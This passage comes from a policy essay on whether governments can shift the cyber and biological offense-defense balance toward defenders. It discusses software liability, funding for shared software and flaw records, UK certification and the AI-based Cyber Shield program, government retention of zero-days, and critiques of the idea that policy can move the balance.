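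US policy has moved in the other direction. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed making software companies liable for failing to take reasonable care, but Congress has passed no such law. Hundreds of companies signed CISA's secure-design pledge, but it has no penalties. The government required its own suppliers to attest that they followed secure development practices, but in January 2026 the White House budget office dropped the general requirement and let each agency decide. It argued that the old process rewarded paperwork over security. That criticism is partly fair, because nobody has shown that the signed forms reduced flaws, but the replacement gives software makers even less reason to improve security.

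*The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimum security standards for private companies, with evidence of compliance that computers can check. That could answer the complaint about paperwork if the checks tested the software itself. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend security duties to new sectors. Parliament carried the bill over from the session that ended in May 2026 to the next, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026).

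### Paying for shared software and records

A company that pays to secure open-source code also protects its other users, including competitors that pay nothing, so most companies have an incentive to let somebody else pay. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou (2024) estimated that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source didn't exist. Yet before Heartbleed, the OpenSSL project received only about $2,000 a year in donations. After Heartbleed, technology companies pledged nearly $4 million over three years to support it and other neglected projects.

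In 2024, an attack on XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, again showed the danger of relying on exhausted volunteers. The attacker had spent more than two years winning the trust of the tool's main volunteer, then hid a back door in the software. A Microsoft engineer found it by chance after noticing that logins took about half a second longer. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which began in 2022, pays maintainers of basic software and has committed more than €20 million. Nobody has measured how many flaws or attacks such funding prevents. But AI now finds flaws faster than volunteers can repair them, so an extra dollar probably does more good paying for repairs than for more searching.

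Defenders also depend on shared records of software flaws. CVE identifiers let a software maker, a hospital and a scanning company know they are discussing the same flaw. In April 2025, the US contract to run the CVE program came within a day of expiring before CISA extended it. NIST, which adds severity ratings and lists of affected products to the records, already had a backlog of more than 18,000 records by September 2024. In April 2026, it stopped trying to analyze every new record and gave priority to flaws that attackers were exploiting and flaws in software important to the government.

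That is a sensible way to ration a scarce service. But organizations that rely on NIST's ratings to decide what to patch now have less information on most flaws, in a year when the number of records has roughly doubled. Large companies can buy the missing analysis from private suppliers, but small ones often can't.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lost about a third of its staff in 2025. That September, the federal government also ended its funding for a center that shares threat warnings with state and local governments, and the center began charging for membership. These cuts save money immediately, but any breaches they cause will come later and be hard to trace to the cuts.

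### Help for organizations that can't protect themselves

Requiring hospitals and utilities to improve their security doesn't give them the money or staff to do it. In March 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. Three states and two water industry groups sued, arguing partly that the agency had exceeded its powers and that small systems couldn't afford the costs. The agency withdrew the rule that October.

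Britain relies more on certification and free services. Its Cyber Essentials scheme certifies that an organization has basic protections, such as prompt updates and control over who can access what. The NCSC (2024) reported that businesses with these protections were 92 percent less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. The true effect is probably smaller, because careful businesses are more likely to seek certification. Even half that reduction would be well worth the few hundred pounds that the scheme costs a small firm.

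Certifications grew by almost 20 percent in the past year, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. A new £2.4 million fund pays 75 percent of the cost for smaller firms getting their first certificate. At £300 each, it would cover about 8,000 of the more than one million British businesses with employees. The UK Government has separately promised £90 million to strengthen the defenses of small and medium-sized businesses.

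The NCSC also runs a free service called Early Warning, which tells organizations about signs of an attack on their networks. Enrollment rose by 52 percent in a year, and the service notified 8,500 organizations of suspected break-ins. Adding a member costs little, so the service suits organizations that can't afford to monitor threats themselves. But a warning helps only if someone reads it and knows what to do, and the NCSC hasn't published how many of the 8,500 organizations stopped the attack in time.

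### Cyber Shield

Cyber Shield is Britain's most ambitious attempt to provide such services automatically. It would use pairs of AI agents, a "red" one that probes a network for weaknesses and a "blue" one that defends it. The organization that owns the network would control both, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Some automatic scanning of British networks already happens, but fully autonomous repair doesn't exist yet.

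The NCSC describes Cyber Shield as a five-year program in which the NCSC supplies the central platform and data, while private companies build the defensive tools. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) allocates £60 million, including £25 million for a competition to support British developers. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) describes this as money for the first phase. The government will also explore a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies try new products under supervision. A separate £70 million center will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across the economy.

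The design addresses part of the incentive problem, because the government pays for a platform that no single hospital or utility would build for everyone else. It doesn't yet solve the problem of safe automatic repair, and Martin reported that Dave Chismon of the NCSC has warned organizations not to wait for it. For the next few years, the scanning and warnings will probably help more than the autonomous agents. In a related pilot, the NCSC used advanced AI to search government code and found hundreds of potential flaws, but it is unclear how many were real or have been repaired.

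### Flaws that governments keep

Governments fund defense, but some of their agencies also collect zero-days to break into other countries' networks. Each time an agency finds one, the government can tell the software maker, which protects everyone who installs the patch, or keep it secret for spying. In the United States, a panel from several agencies decides under rules published in 2017, which favor disclosure in most cases and require a yearly review of decisions to keep a flaw. The government disclosed 39 flaws to software makers in the 2023 fiscal year but doesn't say how many it kept.

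Intelligence agencies have serious reasons to keep some flaws secret. Through a single flaw, an agency can learn of a hostile state's plans or a coming terrorist attack, and disclosing the flaw may end that access permanently. Rivals are unlikely to show the same restraint. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, which may give its spies an early look at them. Secrecy exposes the public only if somebody else finds or steals the flaw, and in RAND's data the chance of public rediscovery was 5.76 percent a year.

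That figure is less reassuring for a government that keeps many flaws or keeps them for a long time. At the same rate, a flaw kept for five years would have a 26 percent chance of becoming public through someone else's discovery. If a government kept 20 flaws, the chance of this happening to at least one of them within a year would be 69 percent. AI tools may well raise the rate, because different models often find the same flaws. At 30 percent a year, the five-year chance for a single flaw would be 83 percent.

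WannaCry shows the danger of exploits being stolen. The attack relied on one that the US National Security Agency had reportedly used for more than five years. The agency is thought to have warned Microsoft only after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, the thieves published the exploit in April, and WannaCry struck in May. In England, it forced the National Health Service to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. A month later, NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine that used the same exploit, spread around the world and caused more than $10 billion in damage, as Withers notes.

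Slow patching was also to blame, but an earlier warning would have given victims years to install the update and left attackers far fewer vulnerable machines to reach. The case for disclosing a flaw is strongest when hospitals and utilities at home also use the software. It is weaker for specialized equipment that only a foreign military owns, because keeping the flaw secret puts few other people at risk.

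### How strong the evidence is

The best evidence would compare similar organizations with and without a measure and count successful attacks. None of these measures has that, so this ranking depends on how closely each one's evidence approaches it:

| Rank | Measure | Best available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory-safe languages | Android's flaw counts over several years, and a very large difference between languages |
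| 2 | Safer defaults | A rapid fall in attackers' use of macros, offset by a move to other files |
| 3 | Binding repair deadlines | Faster repair of listed flaws, especially by agencies under the order |
| 4 | Basic certification | Far fewer insurance claims, among firms that chose to take part |
| 5 | Government disclosure of flaws | Measured rediscovery rates and one well-documented disaster |
| 6 | Funding for maintainers and shared records | Clear cases of neglect, but no measured benefit from spending more |
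| 7 | Liability and the Cyber Resilience Act | Sound economic reasoning, but rules too new to have results |
| 8 | Cyber Shield's autonomous repair | None yet |

A measure may rank low because its effect is hard to measure, not only because the effect is weak. No trial can test the effect of removing the shared catalog of software flaws, for example, yet scanning tools, CISA's list and most patching policies depend on it. Liability could also matter more than any measure above it in the table, because it would give software makers a reason to adopt safer languages and defaults without being ordered to.

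The EU's new reports may provide some of the missing evidence. If regulators publish how many exploited flaws each type of product has and how quickly makers fix them, researchers could compare the years before and after the design rules begin in December 2027. They would have to account for better reporting, which can make security appear to get worse while it is improving.

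## Objections to treating the balance as a matter of policy

Spending on clean air, safer programming languages or faster repairs makes sense only if governments can move the offense–defense balance. The argument that they can has three premises:

1. The balance depends on how much attackers and defenders invest, how skilled they are, and what tools and materials they can get.
2. Governments can change these things at a bearable cost.
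3. Attackers don't adapt well enough to cancel the gain.

For AI-powered cyber tools, Withers argues that the net advantage is "not predetermined" and that decisions about research and deployment can shape it. Critics have challenged all three premises, and some doubt that governments should aim for a defensive advantage at all.

### Advantages that investment may not remove

Some advocates of limiting the spread of advanced AI hold that attackers have a lasting advantage in biology and against critical infrastructure, because a pathogen keeps spreading by itself and the computers that run a power plant may go years without security fixes. They compare the problem to missile defense, which the United States has worked on since the 1950s and which still couldn't stop a large Russian attack. If more spending can't fix the problem, they argue, governments should concentrate on keeping dangerous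 capabilities away from attackers.

Missile defense illustrates a problem that developing vaccines one pathogen at a time may also face, but it is a poor comparison for clean air. Firing more missiles can overwhelm a fixed number of interceptors, but releasing more of a pathogen doesn't raise its reproduction number. If clean air and respirators keep *R* below 1, a release ten times as large may infect about ten times as many people, but the outbreak still dies out. In cyberattacks on infrastructure, the attacker's advantage comes largely from old equipment, which owners could replace or disconnect with enough time and money.

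Limiting proliferation is itself a policy that shifts the balance. A terrorist group that can't download a capable model has to train one, steal one or do without, which makes an attack harder. A state that already has its own models is unaffected. So the case for nonproliferation supports the view that access matters, and the disagreement is about which policies work best.

It is less clear how long such limits can last. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that nuclear nonproliferation has required an international inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Governments could partly enforce nonproliferation because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to make. An AI model is a file that people can copy. The article predicts that nonproliferation of AI would gain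 a few months at most, and recommends spending on resilience instead.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) add in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that limits become less feasible as more developers build advanced models, and that limits block useful applications along with harmful ones. If each developer had an independent 90 percent chance of containing a dangerous model for a year, three developers would have a 73 percent chance of all succeeding, but 20 would have only a 12 percent chance.

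Bernardi and colleagues therefore want governments to work on adaptation as well, which means reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who introduced the idea of adaptation buffers, makes a similar argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She thinks using these buffers well is more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to prevent the spread.

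Limits could last longer in biology, because an attacker needs physical materials as well as information. A DNA supplier can refuse an order, although benchtop DNA synthesizers and careless suppliers weaken this control. The biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange told Robert Wiblin in an interview that access controls are useful but insufficient, and that developing defenses faster is the most robust protection.

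### The argument from a stable history

Maxwell Tabarrok (2023) argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that even major inventions rarely move the balance. The price of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, and the price of sequencing a human genome about a million-fold. Yet cyberattacks haven't "taken over the world," and biological attacks haven't noticeably increased. Deaths in war per person varied widely between 1400 and 2013 but show almost no long-run trend. If he is right, policy may not be able to move the balance without unacceptable sacrifices, because a government program changes far less than a major invention can.

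Tabarrok tentatively suggests that a technology that helps only attack or only defense may do little to change which side has the advantage, because most attackers are also defenders. An invading country has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to secure their own computers.

Ben Stewart replied in the comments that technology has often shifted the balance, with cannons and tanks helping attackers and machine guns helping defenders. He also objected to measuring the balance by war deaths, which depend on many other things. He accepted that these shifts don't largely determine how often or how intensely states fight, but thought they could still matter for terrorism, where a cheap weapon can do very expensive damage. Wei Dai and David Manheim, also commenting, pointed out that Tabarrok's explanation is no reassurance about biological weapons, since someone who wants to destroy the world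 isn't also a defender.

A defensive advantage can increase war deaths. O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, notes that strong defenses can prolong a war, as in the First World War. He adds that no conflict in the data before 1600 killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world, while several did in later centuries. A commenter suggested that this might be because more countries were fighting at the same time. The English Civil War, for example, killed about 4.5 percent of the population but hardly affected the world figure. O'Keefe's more important point is that a temporary advantage can be enough for conquest, and a conquered society gains nothing if the balance later recovers.

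If defenders kept the balance stable by adapting, their spending and methods should have changed. Tabarrok reports that the US military's cybersecurity budget grew about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, or nearly fivefold overall. But he thinks this roughly matches growth in the economy and in the share of it that is online, so the cost of protecting each dollar may not have changed.

Changes in method are clearer evidence of adaptation. During the Second World War, Allied codebreakers read German messages encrypted with the Enigma machine. Today, free software encrypts messages so well that attackers generally have to steal a password or trick the user instead. Better encryption made it much safer to do business online, and people moved valuable things online only because they could mostly protect them. The rate of loss can therefore stay fairly stable despite a large shift toward defense.

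Tabarrok's later theory also relies on adaptation. In *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* (2024), he argues that defenders will buy any effective protection that costs less than the loss it prevents. When accurate long-range rifles made it easier to kill a president, the Secret Service bought an armored car and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would pay up to $10 billion to stop them. If it spent $1 billion and lost no ships, the record of losses would look stable, but the navy would be spending 100,000 times as much as the attacker.

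Outcomes can therefore stay stable even when the balance, measured by cost, changes a lot. But that stability depends on someone having the money to adapt and a reason to spend it. The Secret Service has both, since its job is to protect the president and it has a budget for that. Building owners and software makers often lack such a reason, so they may not adapt without a subsidy or a law.

The biological record is too short to show that the risk is low. Fifty years without a deliberate pandemic is consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a constant risk of up to about 6 percent a year. The price of sequencing is also a poor measure of how easy an attack is, because sequencing only reads DNA, and past attackers mostly lacked the skill to make a weapon. If AI supplies that skill, the risk could rise well above its past level.

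### Paying for protection that may never be needed

A government may know how to improve its defenses but find the improvements too expensive. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* estimates that an attacker with AI might design a pathogen in weeks, while getting respirators to a country's critical workers takes months. The comparison leaves out the attacker's laboratory work, which can take much longer than the design. But the defender still has to start paying before knowing whether an attack will come.

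The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy generally. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, and may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

Whether a defense is worth its cost can depend on a probability that nobody knows. A hypothetical program that cost $2 billion a year and would cut the damage from a $10 trillion pandemic by a quarter would pay for itself if the annual chance of such a pandemic were above 0.08 percent, or 1 in 1,250. Nobody can say whether the chance of a deliberate pandemic is that high. But clean air and respirators also work against natural pandemics, and one natural pandemic of that size per century would justify the program by a wide margin. The best response to uncertainty about attacks is therefore to favor defenses that are useful even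 if no attack occurs. Google's move to Rust is an example in computing, because it also saved developers time.

### Attackers who move and budgets that lapse

Attackers can respond to stronger defenses by choosing weaker targets. Suppose a gang has time to attack 50 clinics a year and chooses among 1,000 equally weak ones. If 500 clinics improve their security enough that the gang avoids them, it still attacks 50 clinics a year, and the annual risk to each of the other 500 doubles from 5 to 10 percent.

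This displacement depends on the gang having limited time. If AI agents let it attack all 1,000 clinics, protecting 500 would halve the number of victims, because the gang would already be attacking the rest. The agents would increase the total harm, but protecting one clinic would no longer push an attack onto another.

Attackers can also change their methods, as criminals did when Microsoft blocked macros. If they were already using the easiest method, switching should make attacks somewhat harder. But defenders may gain little when the alternatives are nearly as good, as they seem to have been for macros.

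A biological attacker who can't easily infect people through the air might turn to food or water. Commenters on *Focus on broad and passive defense technologies*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, discussed a comparison with the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that German forces bypassed in 1940. One commenter wasn't very worried about this switch, because a self-replicating pathogen is probably the most dangerous weapon available to people with few resources. If so, most alternatives would kill fewer people. The post also suggests that broad defenses could deter attackers who expect to fail, though its author worked on far-ultraviolet light and acknowledges possible bias.

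Defenders can also lose their gains when funding ends. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic*, an essay on the future of biosecurity, discusses a proposed 2026 budget cut to BARDA, the US agency that funds work to develop medical countermeasures. A program with a 5 percent chance of cancellation each year has about a 36 percent chance of lasting 20 years. Code written in a safer language stays safer after a cut, but air filters need replacing, and a vaccine trial team that disbands may take years to rebuild.

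### The weakest premise in each domain

In biology, the weakest premise is that the burden of defense is bearable. Clean air and respirators could block much of the spread of many airborne pathogens, and an attacker couldn't easily get around them. But a government has to pay for them through years when nothing happens, and the public has to use the respirators. The premise that investment affects the balance is also weaker here than in computing, because a contagious agent gives attackers an advantage that no policy removes.

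In computing, the weakest premise is that attackers won't adapt enough to cancel the gain. Defenders can often afford the measures that work best, and sometimes save money by adopting them. But attackers can change targets or methods within days, and each new program may introduce new flaws. Defenses that reach all users at once hold up better than those that protect only their owner.

### When defense looks like offense

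Even if governments can shift the balance toward defense, doing so may frighten their rivals. Jervis's security dilemma is worse when countries can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, and some biodefense research is very hard to distinguish from weapons work. In September 2001, The New York Times reported that the US government had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ-production plant made from commercially available equipment. Officials said they wanted to understand the threat and that the work was legal. A rival that discovered such a project would have had little reason to believe them.

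Open work can also attract accusations. In 2022, Russia claimed that US-supported laboratories in Ukraine were part of a biological weapons program. UN officials said they knew of no such program, and the Security Council rejected Russia's request for an investigation. Transparency helps other countries judge such claims, but it can't stop a government from making them.

Governments can reduce this problem by choosing defenses that can't be used to make weapons, such as air filters. Secret work on dangerous pathogens should have to meet a much higher standard, because it may alarm rivals even if it produces useful knowledge. This distinction is harder to draw in computing, where attack and defense require the same skills. But states already expect their rivals to have capable hackers, so installing patches is unlikely to provoke anyone.

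Purely defensive equipment can still be destabilizing. The essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* (2026), from The Course Correct, gives the example of anti-ballistic missiles. A country that can stop retaliation has less to fear from striking first. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit these defenses partly for this reason.

The essay extends the point with an invented country, Countryland, that builds walls against its neighbors. One neighbor, Stateground, has secret biological weapons but has never used them for fear of infecting its own people. The walls would keep the disease inside Countryland, so Stateground could attack more safely. The Course Correct acknowledges that this might not happen if many people still crossed the border. Real countries are rarely sealed off so completely, and clean air inside Countryland would make an attack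 on it less effective. A more realistic worry is that a state could protect its own population before releasing a pathogen elsewhere. Sharing protective equipment widely would reduce that state's advantage.

### Statecraft and technology

The main claim in The Course Correct is that technologies have no intrinsic balance, because the balance depends on the countries, their goals and who attacks. For example, Countryland must spend three times as much to invade its rival Nationplace as Nationplace spends on defense, a ratio of 3:1. But Nationplace can invade Countryland for a sixth of what Countryland must spend on defense, a ratio of 1:6. Multiplying the ratios gives a combined figure:

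3 × 1/6 = 1/2

A figure below 1 means that the relationship as a whole favors attack. Countryland's walls change the second ratio to 1:1 and raise the combined figure to 3. But if they also leave Countryland with a figure of 1/50 in its conflict with Stateground, the geometric mean of the two figures is only about 1/4, so the system as a whole still favors attack even though one border is much safer. According to the essay, nobody has settled how to combine separate conflicts into one number.

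*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states do worst at an intermediate balance, so a policy that shifted the balance only partway from a strong offensive advantage toward defense could leave them worse off.

The Course Correct concludes that "Peace comes from statecraft rather than innovation." It criticizes a "naive" version of defensive acceleration, an approach associated with Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) favors speeding up technology while prioritizing technology that helps people defend themselves.

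The claim that technologies have no intrinsic balance supports the case for policy, because people may be able to change a balance that depends on circumstances. Treaties and alliances are policies too, though they mostly affect whether a state wants to attack, not how easy an attack would be. The essay is right that better defenses can't replace them in relations between states. Its argument is much weaker for a lone attacker or a small group intent on mass killing, because governments have little influence over them through diplomacy. The essay accepts that governments are always the defenders against a lone bioterrorist, and calls some defensive acceleration "very promising."
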